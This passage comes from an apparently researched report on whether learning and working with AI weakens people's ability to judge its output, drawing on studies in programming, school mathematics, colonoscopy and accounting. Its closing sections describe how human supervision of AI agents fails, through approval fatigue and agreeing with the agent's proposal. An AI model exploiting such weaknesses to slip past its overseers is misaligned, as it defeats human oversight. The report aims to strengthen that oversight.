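The main obstacle is time. Meeting each of 300 students for twenty minutes takes 100 hours, not counting the time to mark essays. MIT's committee expects assessment to need more teaching assistants and class time, and it asks whether the university should limit class sizes.

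Teachers can also grade the drafts that lead up to the final essay. The committee suggests having students write early drafts by hand in class, setting regular deadlines with feedback at each stage, and collecting portfolios of work over a semester. Students could also submit a version history, a record of how a document changed as they wrote it. If it showed that the essay appeared within a few minutes, the teacher would have good reason to ask questions.

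This response encourages revision more than any of the others, because students earn credit for improving their work. It could also teach critique if students had to explain each change. But it is less secure than an exam, because a student could copy out AI text slowly, or ask AI for a weak first draft and several better ones. Supervising only the first draft is a sensible compromise, since students then have work of their own to improve, even if they get help later.

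### Separating work with AI from work without it

Some universities set both assessments that exclude AI and assessments that allow it. Fleming and Harrison-Graves describe a "two lane model" at the University of Bath, where an assessment must either take place in a closed setting without AI or assume that students will use it. The model avoids the weakest arrangement, a ban on AI in work done at home, which a university can't enforce.

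MIT's committee offers instructors four policies: allowing AI freely, limiting it to a supporting role, requiring it or prohibiting it. It acknowledges that a complete ban is hard to enforce outside class. It expects many courses to choose the limited policy, under which students may ask AI for feedback but not to solve the problem. But that restriction seems just as hard to enforce, so the policy will work mainly for students who already want to do the work themselves.

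In a two-lane system, if the closed lane contains only short exams and students do all their long assignments with AI, they may never write and revise a long argument alone. A course could avoid this by having students write an essay over several supervised sessions. MIT's committee reports that several instructors want rooms where students can complete extended assignments without AI, but universities would have to provide the space and staff.

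The open lane could lead students to critique AI output more if they earned marks for finding faults in an AI draft, as Mahmoud proposes for programming courses. If they earn marks only for the quality of the finished essay, they have an incentive to accept a good AI draft. Stephenson and Armstrong recommend combining the two kinds of assessment. They also urge universities to keep teaching essay writing, which students who already depend on AI may never have learned properly.

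Other universities leave more to individual teachers. In Sweden, Karolinska Institutet's *Generative AI and assessment* offers staff suggestions rather than rules for adapting their assessments. *The perfect storm*, a report on British universities, warns that differences between departments can give students on the same degree inconsistent experiences. Graduates with the same degree may therefore have had very different amounts of practice, which makes the degree a less useful guide for anyone hiring people to evaluate AI output.

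### What the test scores can show

If education is already producing weaker judges of text, reading tests might show it. The largest international source is PISA, which tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs PISA and tested about 760,000 students in 2025. Between 2015 and 2025, average reading scores across its member countries fell by 28 points, equivalent to about a year and a half of learning, and mathematics scores fell by 22 points. Both 2025 averages were the lowest on record.

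The OECD reports particularly steep declines in reading in the last three years, including in students' ability to evaluate information and connect several sources, which are skills that evaluators of AI output need. The rate of "hasty reading", in which students read quickly but inaccurately, nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9%. Hasty readers are less likely to notice when a fluent essay depends on a false claim.

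Chatbots can't have caused the whole decline, because much of it happened before they were widely available. The previous round of PISA, held in 2022, had already recorded what the OECD calls an unprecedented drop, and ChatGPT appeared only late that year. The OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* also reports that results in some countries have stagnated or fallen for well over a decade.

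The steep fall in reading scores since 2022 coincided with the spread of chatbots, but that doesn't show that chatbots caused it. These students also went through the pandemic as children, and more than a quarter said that digital devices distracted their classmates in most or all science lessons. In the United States, reading scores fell by 14 points between 2022 and 2025 (The Pulse of NH, *US students' reading scores take a dive, new data shows*, 2026), while mathematics and science scores were flat (Sawchuk, *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam*, 2026). Chatbots can do mathematics homework too, so anyone who blames them would have to explain why only reading scores fell. One possible explanation is that students are reading summaries instead of whole texts, but this can't be tested with PISA's averages.

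PISA also found that students who used AI for schoolwork such as summarising, drafting or research scored about 20 points lower in science than students who didn't use AI, a gap of roughly a year of schooling. If AI had caused that whole gap and half of all students used it this way, average science scores would have fallen by about 10 points, but they were stable between 2022 and 2025. Recovery from the pandemic could have hidden some harm, but more likely, much of the gap exists because students who were already struggling turned to AI more often.

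Some schools teach pupils to assess the quality of what AI produces. The OECD found that, among frequent AI users, pupils who had these lessons and used AI to help them learn tended to score higher than those who didn't have the lessons. But advantaged pupils were more likely to have them, so the lessons may not explain the higher scores.

None of these scores measures writing. PISA can show that 15-year-olds read less well than they did a decade ago, but not whether they can still build an argument or improve a draft. Averages also show little about the strongest students. The United States had the largest gap between strong and weak readers of any country in the results, so a 14-point fall in the average could leave its best readers almost unaffected.

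## Do people who learn with AI become worse at finding its errors?

Unlike PISA's averages, experiments can separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed in students' lives, because researchers choose at random who learns with AI. In several of these experiments, people who let AI solve their practice problems did worse once they had to work alone, while people who asked it for hints or explanations seemed to lose little or nothing. Very few researchers have tested whether people became worse at finding errors, and those who did studied small groups of programmers.

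### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin designed the experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) with the supervision of AI in mind. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research through the company's fellowship programme. They recruited 52 programmers who had used Python for at least a year but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. Programmers often have to learn a new library at work.

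Half of the participants, chosen at random, had an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran. The other was to write code that retrieved records without failing when some were missing.

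All the programmers then took a quiz without AI. It tested three skills, which the researchers chose because people need them to oversee AI-written code: debugging (finding and diagnosing errors), reading code to work out what it does, and understanding the ideas behind the library. They left out questions on writing code, because a programmer can easily fix syntax errors with a web search or an AI query.

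According to Anthropic's summary, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the gap is large, at 0.738 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average programmer who worked without AI did better than about 77% of those who had it. But each group had only 26 people, so the true gap could be between about 0.2 and 1.3 standard deviations.

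The AI group gained little in return. They finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be due to chance. However, all of them completed the second task, while four people in the other group ran out of time.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because programmers without AI had to deal with more errors. The typical programmer in that group ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical AI user ran into one. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio, and nobody could fix them without learning how it worked. This is a good explanation, but the researchers had not planned to compare types of question, so the comparison needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

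### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six patterns in how people used the assistant:

| Pattern | People | What they did | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation then comprehension | 2 | Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 24 min | 86% |
| Hybrid code and explanation | 3 | Asked for code and an explanation together | 24 min | 68% |
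| Conceptual inquiry | 7 | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 22 min | 65% |
| Delegation | 4 | Had AI write everything | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | 4 | Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative debugging | 4 | Repeatedly had AI find and fix problems | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the programmers who had no AI. This suggests that people can learn as well with AI as without it, but the comparison is biased in favor of the AI users because it counts only the more engaged half of them. It counts everyone in the group without AI, including people who would have delegated the work if they could. The more engaged half of the group without AI may have scored well above 69%.

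The people who had AI find their errors are the most relevant to oversight, and they had the lowest scores. But there were only four of them, and they may have asked for so much help because they were already struggling. Anthropic states in its summary that the analysis does not show that the patterns of AI use caused the scores.

People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, so the effort that mattered was in understanding the code.

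The study was also limited to one library and one session of about an hour, with the quiz straight afterwards. The researchers paid participants a flat fee and told them to work as fast as possible, which may have encouraged delegation. The study used GPT-4o, which was an old model by the time the paper appeared. Shen and Tamkin expect today's coding agents to reduce learning further, because users can take even less part in the work. That seems likely for people who delegate, though newer models may give better explanations to those who ask.

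### Two chatbots in a mathematics class

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reports a much larger experiment in school mathematics, which compared two chatbots built on GPT-4. GPT Base worked much like ordinary ChatGPT and usually gave the solution to anyone who asked. GPT Tutor had instructions to give hints but never the full solution. Its instructions also included the correct answer and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers.

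*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school. The researchers assigned whole classes to one chatbot or to none. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic and the students practised it, using a chatbot or only their books and notes. They then took a closed-book exam on very similar problems. Both practice and exam counted towards their grades.

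| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

With students' earlier grades taken into account, GPT Base raised practice scores by nearly half but lowered exam scores by about a sixth, or 0.2 standard deviations. A lasting fall of that size in people's ability to judge AI output would greatly reduce the number of experts, as in the earlier example of a million graduates. But the experiment measured only how well students had just learned one topic.

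GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores almost unchanged. Its safeguards therefore prevented the harm seen with GPT Base but added no measurable learning. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor withheld solutions and had access to the right answers, so the exam scores alone can't show which difference mattered more.

The students who used GPT Base did not realize they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. Students who feel that practice went well have no reason to change how they use the chatbot.

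### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether using AI also makes people less willing to keep trying. The researchers ran three online experiments with 1,222 Americans. Some people had GPT-5 beside the problems. The researchers had already given it the solutions, so people could get an answer just by typing "answer?". They then removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more problems. Everyone could skip a problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

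| Task | People analysed | Solved alone (AI group / others) | Skipped (AI group / others) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The researchers point out a flaw in the first experiment. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were weak at fractions could reach three with AI. The AI group therefore probably kept more weak participants. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before introducing the AI, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping in that experiment could have been due to chance.

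Reading comprehension is closer to what an evaluator does, and the AI group did worse on both measures in that experiment. But it was the smallest of the experiments, and each person answered only three questions alone.

Each session lasted about a quarter of an hour, which is too short for people to forget how to add fractions. The people without AI probably did better because they had warmed up on a series of problems, while many in the AI group had hardly practised. Liu and colleagues also suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder. Even if evaluators lost no skill, this could make them less willing to check AI output, because much of checking is tedious work, such as looking up whether a cited book exists.

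Cheating may have distorted the results. In one of Shen and Tamkin's online trial runs, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and explicit warnings reduced this only to about 25%. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by changing recruitment platforms and checking screen recordings. Liu and colleagues only asked people not to use outside help. If some of the comparison group had their own AI open throughout, they would still have had it after the sidebar disappeared, and the experiments would exaggerate the harm.

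### What the brain recordings show

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, is the most widely discussed study of writing with AI. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, while 54 people wrote essays. According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), people using ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain networks involved in memory, attention and control. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt".

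They also reported that ChatGPT users were still less engaged when they wrote without it in a final session. But *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 people remained for that session, which is very few for a claim about lasting effects. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue that its findings should be interpreted more conservatively.

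We would also expect weaker connectivity during the writing if ChatGPT was doing much of the work, so it can't show whether the participants' own abilities declined. The poor recall is more informative, because people who can't remember an argument have probably not thought hard about whether it holds. Still, nobody asked the participants to find a flaw in an essay.

### When learning with AI works well

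Other trials found that AI helped people learn. Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard built an AI tutor for an introductory physics course and compared it with the course's usual classes. They found that students learned more from the tutor at home than in the classes. The University of Virginia's *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning in Introductory Physics*, a commentary on the trial, points out that this was a demanding comparison, because the classes used active learning, in which students work on problems and get feedback, rather than lectures, which are easier to improve on.

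According to KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, students did the same activities in both settings. Kestin gave the AI tutor the feedback notes he planned to use in class and told it to have students try a problem before it revealed the answer. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports that the researchers saw the greatest advantage in using the tutor to introduce difficult material, which would leave class time for advanced problem-solving and group work.

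Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* reports that adding AI to live mathematics tutoring by text improved students' results in two later randomised trials. In one, 165 students aged 13 to 15 received replies drafted by LearnLM, an AI tutoring system from Google. A human tutor approved or edited each reply before the student saw it. This protects students from the AI's mistakes only because the tutor can already recognise them.

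*Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, a 2026 meta-analysis of surgical skills training, combined four studies with 268 participants. Experts rated trainees with AI tutoring slightly higher than trainees with human teachers, by 0.20 points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.39), but the researchers rated the certainty of the evidence as low. The result suggests that AI tutoring can work for practical skills, where the trainee still has to perform the procedure.

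The main difference between these trials and the discouraging ones is whether students still had to attempt the problems themselves. GPT Base did that work for them. Harvard's tutor did the teacher's work and left the problems to the students. GPT Tutor also left the problems to the students, and the harm seen with GPT Base largely disappeared.

Giving learners answers isn't always harmful. Harvard's tutor eventually revealed them, and Shen and Tamkin's two best-scoring AI users had the assistant write their code before they asked about it. *Knowledge Markers* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which beginners used an AI code generator for simple programming tasks. They completed more tasks than others and did no worse when they later worked without it. Answers seem to do the most harm when learners use them instead of attempting the problem and never work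 out why the answers are right.

Studies also differ in whether the final test allows AI. If Bastani and colleagues had stopped after the practice problems, GPT Base would have looked like a success. A test that allows AI measures what a person and an AI system can achieve together, which is often what an employer wants to know, but it can't show what the person would notice if the AI were wrong.

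*Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) cites a review of 58 studies of AI agents in programming education. About two-thirds of the studies reported that relying too heavily on AI led to superficial learning. This count doesn't show how much shallower the learning was or how many students were affected. The paper concludes that how the teaching is structured matters more than whether students have access to AI.

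### What surveys cannot settle

Experiments lasting an hour can't show what years of using AI do to a student's habits. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) explored that question by surveying 299 STEM students at five North American universities. The students reported how often they used AI, how much they trusted it, and how they approached their coursework.

Students who used AI more reported less of every habit the researchers asked about. A student whose AI use was one standard deviation above another's would typically score 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection (monitoring their own understanding), 0.41 lower on critical thinking and 0.21 lower on wanting to understand why something works. Previous experience with AI did not protect students from this pattern, and those who enjoyed technology, took risks and felt confident with computers were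 more prone to it.

Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a cycle in which using AI weakens students' habits of thought, which then makes them rely on it more. Their survey fits that idea, but the results would look much the same if students who already disliked reflecting chose to use AI more. A heavy workload or some other factor could also cause both the weaker habits and the reliance on AI. The researchers acknowledge that they found associations, not causes. They also relied on students' descriptions of themselves, and Bastani's students show how wrong those can be.

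Liu and colleagues' second experiment shows how misleading such comparisons can be. When the researchers asked people in the AI group how they had used it, 61% said mainly for direct answers. These people later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. People who said they had ignored the AI solved 89%, far more than the 77% in the comparison group, although neither group had used AI. This is most likely because keener or more able people chose to ignore it. Such self-selection probably also explains part of the 11-point gap between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints.

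The groups had started with similar scores, which counts against this explanation. But the first test consisted of three easy problems, so it could well have missed differences that appeared on harder ones.

### Do the losses last?

Delayed tests provide better evidence on lasting effects. Choudhuri and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Barcaui in which undergraduates with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did substantially worse on tests several weeks after studying. Barcaui attributed this to students skipping useful but effortful work, such as taking notes and quizzing themselves. The delayed results make it harder to dismiss those from immediate tests as a brief loss of concentration when the AI is taken away.

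*PAUSE* also cites a 2026 analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could easily answer, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. Unlike the survey, this analysis recorded what students did rather than what they reported. But nobody assigned them to use AI, so other changes since 2022 may have contributed.

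There is much less evidence of this kind for subjects other than mathematics. FutureEd, an American education think tank, interviewed the researcher Rismanchian about *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper on mathematics students. Rismanchian fears that the same thing may be happening in writing and science.

### What the theory of practice predicts

In *Is AI making us stupid?* (2026), the psychologists Cash, Kelly and colleagues explain these results with the idea behind Bainbridge's warning, that people acquire and keep skills through practice. They conclude that handing the practice to AI will "almost certainly" interfere with learning the skill.

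Cash and colleagues distinguish skills, such as arithmetic, from basic abilities, such as working memory and attention. Training programmes have mostly failed to improve basic abilities, and people who practise one mental task tend to get better only at that task. The researchers infer that basic abilities may also be hard to damage. If so, a student who lets AI write essays may become a worse essayist without becoming less intelligent. Cash and colleagues leave open whether heavy use of AI in early childhood, or over decades, could do broader harm.

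If practice improves only the task that people practise, writing would teach people to judge mainly through the judging it involves, as the Columbus essay suggested. Shen and Tamkin's results fit this well. The programmers without AI found their own errors as well as writing code, and their advantage over the AI users was largest in debugging.

Using AI can also leave people with less knowledge for judging its answers. Cash and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Melumad and Yun in which people learned about a topic using either Google search or an AI system, then wrote advice to a friend without help. The AI users spent less time learning and learned less, and readers found their advice less helpful. People using search had to open several pages and combine what they found, while the AI did this for its users. Someone who reads only an AI summary of Columbus's voyage may never come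 across the historians' argument against the flat-Earth story.

Cash and colleagues stress that the harm depends on how people use AI. A student might have AI submit an answer, review an answer it gives, also ask it for an explanation, or ask only how to start. They expect these uses to have different effects and cite early evidence that AI feedback can improve people's later work without AI. Imitating AI's output can also improve later unaided work, including writing, which is consistent with research on learning from exemplars.

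### Who has tested error-finding?

Most of these studies tested something other than finding errors:

| Study | What it measured without AI | Did it test finding errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Debugging, reading code and concepts | Yes, in some questions |
| Study of beginners in *Knowledge Markers* | Finding and fixing a fault in a program | Yes |
| Bastani and colleagues | Solving mathematics problems | No |
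| Liu and colleagues | Solving fractions and reading problems | No |
| *Your Brain on ChatGPT* | Recall of an essay, and brain activity | No |
| Kestin and colleagues | Knowledge of physics | No |
| Choudhuri and colleagues | Students' accounts of their habits | No |

In the study of beginners, researchers switched off the AI in a code editor and asked people to find and fix a race condition, a fault that appears when parts of a program run in an unexpected order. Of the 26 who had worked without AI, 18 succeeded, compared with 6 of the 26 who had used AI without supervision. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. But people who write a program themselves know it better, so some of the gap may come from familiarity with the code. Evaluators usually lack that advantage because they judge work they have never seen before. The task also required a repair, so some people may have found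 the fault but been unable to fix it.

As in the power-engineering exam, people in both programming studies knew there were errors to find. Unlike in the exam, the researchers had chosen the errors.

Bastani and colleagues' practice sessions come closest to a test with AI's own errors. The researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each practice problem ten times, and it was right only 51% of the time. About 42% of its answers contained faulty reasoning, and about 8% contained an arithmetic error. Students could have caught some of these mistakes, particularly the arithmetic errors, because they knew arithmetic well.

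There is little sign that students caught the errors of GPT Base, the chatbot they practised with. On problems it always solved correctly, it would have raised practice scores by an estimated 36 percentage points. On problems where it always reasoned wrongly, students would have scored about 9 points lower than classmates who had only books. Arithmetic errors did at least as much damage, lowering scores by an estimated 13 points on problems where the chatbot always made them. Bastani and colleagues conclude that many students were simply copying its answers.

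However, students who had received a faulty solution did not do noticeably worse on the matching exam problem than other GPT Base users. They had apparently just failed to learn the method, rather than learning the chatbot's mistakes as the idea of mis-skilling would predict.

Bastani and colleagues couldn't tell whether students were unable to spot the errors or unwilling to look for them. They also didn't show the faulty solutions to students who had practised without AI, so nobody knows whether those students would have caught more errors. Shen and Tamkin's experiment could test this for programmers if it ended with both groups reviewing new AI-written Trio code without knowing how much of it is wrong.

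## Do people who are already skilled lose the ability to check AI?

Most of today's experts learned their subjects before chatbots existed, but they could lose their skills if AI takes over the work that kept them in practice. The number of people able to check AI would then fall sooner than changes in education alone would cause, and students would learn from less capable people.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

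The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that adopted such software in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software was on some days and off others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

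The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without it afterwards. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, but that can't explain much of it. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so even a ten-point drop in the share of older patients would have lowered the detection rate by only about two points. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before.

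A change in Polish health policy is harder to dismiss as an explanation. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. These patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that the researchers didn't record. In the later procedures done with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3%, below their earlier rate without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that using AI had made the doctors worse at working without it, so the software looked more helpful than it was. But the low rate with AI would also make sense if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

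The study can't show which doctors got worse. On average, each performed about 42 unassisted procedures before AI and 34 after. With so few procedures, one doctor's detection rate could change by ten points through luck alone. The two centres with the best initial results had the largest falls, as would happen if their early results had been partly lucky. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians and treats this study as an early signal.

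Three months is also a very short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the software and were less focused and motivated without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when AI was helping them look for growths. If inattention was the cause, the doctors still had their skill but weren't using it fully. An adenoma missed through inattention is just as bad for the patient, but attention should be much easier to restore than lost knowledge.

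### A trial that removed the AI again

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, looked for a lasting loss of skill and didn't find one. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the procedures in which a doctor found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) measuring 5 millimetres or more.

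| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. When they stopped using it, they did about as well as at the start, after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Using AI apparently hadn't reduced their skill or led to any lasting improvement. Among the experienced doctors, three finished with lower detection rates than they started with and three with higher ones.

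Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore fade after people stop using AI. But most people who oversee AI at work will keep using it, so their situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors.

The Norwegian result also does not rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the statistical uncertainty includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. They gained nothing from the AI and may have mostly ignored it, in which case they had little reason to become dependent on it. The study also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which an inattentive doctor might be most likely to miss.

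Pedersen and colleagues describe another contrary result. In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, detection without AI held steady after the software was introduced. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls it "a reassuring signal". However, doctors may improve with experience over three years, which could hide some loss of skill.

These studies measured how well doctors find growths without AI. Doctors need that skill to check the AI, because it gives them a better chance of noticing a growth that the software missed. But none of the studies tested whether doctors could catch the AI's mistakes.

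### Accountants who didn't know what was missing

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm in northern Europe that discovered a loss of skill only after it removed the software responsible. For seven years, the software had calculated how much value clients' buildings, vehicles and machines lost each year and produced the necessary tax reports. The firm dropped it in 2015 to simplify its computer systems.

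Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking about figures that didn't match. Depreciation, the yearly loss in an asset's value, can differ between a company's accounts and its tax return, and somebody has to track the difference. The old program had done this automatically. Now nobody at the firm was doing it, and one accountant said they hadn't known it needed doing. The firm had to call in consultants from the program's supplier.

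The accountants had been legally responsible for the reports but had submitted them without examining them closely. When the tax agency asked questions, one accountant copied the program's suggested replies. The accountants also rarely looked at the program's explanations of its calculations. Only one employee had to keep up with rule changes and pass them on to the others, and that person left soon after the program was gone.

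Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain this as a vicious circle. The program made the work easier, so people became complacent and stopped checking and learning. As their skills weakened, they found the work harder to do without the program, so they depended on it more. The firm had no obvious reason to intervene, because the program saved time and almost never made mistakes.

The evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, and nobody tested the accountants' skills before or after. But the firm made real errors, so this is stronger evidence than people's fears of losing their skills. Two of the accountants had joined around the time the program arrived and may never have learned to handle the difficult cases, so this isn't purely a case of deskilling. The program also followed fixed rules, whereas a chatbot that makes visible mistakes more often would give its users more reason to stay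 alert.

The accountants recovered by rebuilding the program's calculations in spreadsheets, studying tax law, attending compulsory training and writing manuals for one another. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving. They had old records and outside experts to learn from, which a whole profession that had lost the same skill might not have.

### What engineers and office workers report

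Much of the other evidence is self-reported. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. Respondents reported using Claude, the company's AI model, in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could hand over no more than a fifth of their work without supervising it.

The report describes a "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes coding skills that people may lose by using Claude too much. One employee worried less about working without AI than about "my ability to safely use AI for the tasks that I care about". A security engineer recalled Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only an experienced person would have recognised as a problem.

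Some staff explained how the loss might happen. An engineer who tracks down a difficult fault by hand reads a lot of irrelevant code and documentation, but learns how the system works along the way. Claude often goes straight to the fault, so the engineer doesn't learn this.

Others disagreed. One said that testing ideas faster had helped them learn. Another admitted losing skills but said they no longer needed them and could relearn them. A third doubted that programming would ever return to how it was before AI. This is a good reason not to regret losing the skill of writing code by hand, but it answers the worry about supervision only if people can supervise code well without that skill.

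The interviews also suggest that experts may teach less even if they keep their own skills. Junior staff now take many of their questions to Claude first. One senior engineer was sad about this, but thought the juniors got better answers and learned faster.

Anthropic didn't test anyone's skills. The responses weren't anonymous, and the people interviewed were the first 53 to reply, who may have had unusually strong opinions. Claude has become more capable since the interviews, so engineers probably hand more of their work to it now.

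Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, surveyed a much wider range of workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. They asked 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week for examples of how they used it. Participants said they had thought critically in 59% of the 936 examples. They were less likely to say so when they were more confident that the AI could do the task, and more likely when they were more confident that they could do it themselves.

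If self-confidence reflects real skill, people who lose skill may also check less. But the survey can't establish that, and checking less can be sensible when the AI is good at the task. Participants also gave reasons for not thinking critically that had little to do with ability, such as time pressure or believing it wasn't part of their job.

Participants generally said that AI reduced the effort of thinking critically. This doesn't show that their ability declined, because people can save effort on a task and still be able to do it. Lee and colleagues asked participants about particular tasks, not whether their skills had changed over time. About 72% of the participants were under 35, so the survey also provides little evidence about experts with decades of experience.

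*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (2026) surveyed lung specialists about perceived risk. Such surveys can identify skills worth testing, but they too can't show that anyone has lost those skills.

### How overseeing AI could wear people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI can itself damage people's ability to oversee it. Someone supervising an AI agent has to follow its plan, the tools it uses and its intermediate results, which often appear faster than the person can read them, while also trying to do their own work. The agent repeatedly asks for permission to continue. If most requests are harmless, approving them becomes a habit, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". People who see the agent's proposal before forming their own view are also more likely to agree with it.

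The paper adds Bainbridge's longer-term worry that supervisors who no longer do the underlying work gradually lose the knowledge they need to check it. The argument therefore combines fatigue, which supervisors can recover from with rest, and lost knowledge, which they have to relearn. The colonoscopy studies fit fatigue better, since the Polish doctors' detection rate fell within months and the Norwegian doctors showed no lasting loss. The accountants are a better example of lost knowledge.

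Mitchell and colleagues report no experiment of their own. Their evidence for longer-term decline comes partly from developers' personal accounts and the brain-recording study of essay writers, in which no one had to find an error. Their case is therefore persuasive about the difficulty of supervising agents, but much weaker on how quickly and how much experts' skills decline.

They doubt that better explanations and records of what an agent did would solve the problem, because people rarely study explanations closely, and an explanation can itself be wrong or make people too trusting. The accountants' experience supports this, since their program had a feature for explaining itself and they hardly ever used it.

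### Remedies at work

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people preserve their skills by regularly working without AI, retraining from time to time, and alternating between doing the same task with and without AI. Bainbridge made a similar suggestion for plant operators. The accountants' recovery suggests that people can rebuild a skill by returning to unaided work. But the Polish doctors performed nearly half of their later colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate still appears to have fallen. If AI did cause that fall, regular unaided work may not be enough to keep people attentive.

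Other remedies deal with attention. Supervisors could record their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, or say what evidence would change their mind. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which making people wait for the AI's answer, or interact with it, reduced their acceptance of wrong recommendations more than simple explanations did. This is some of the best evidence for any remedy, but it concerns how people use advice, not whether they keep their skills over the years. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that users may dislike systems designed this way.

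Employers can reduce the amount of checking too. They can let programs check whatever needs no human judgement, ask for approval only of decisions that matter, and group related actions so that a supervisor can assess them together. Breaks and shorter shifts would help tired supervisors. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rewarding supervisors for checking carefully instead of for how much work they approve, and not letting anyone approve output if they benefit from its approval.

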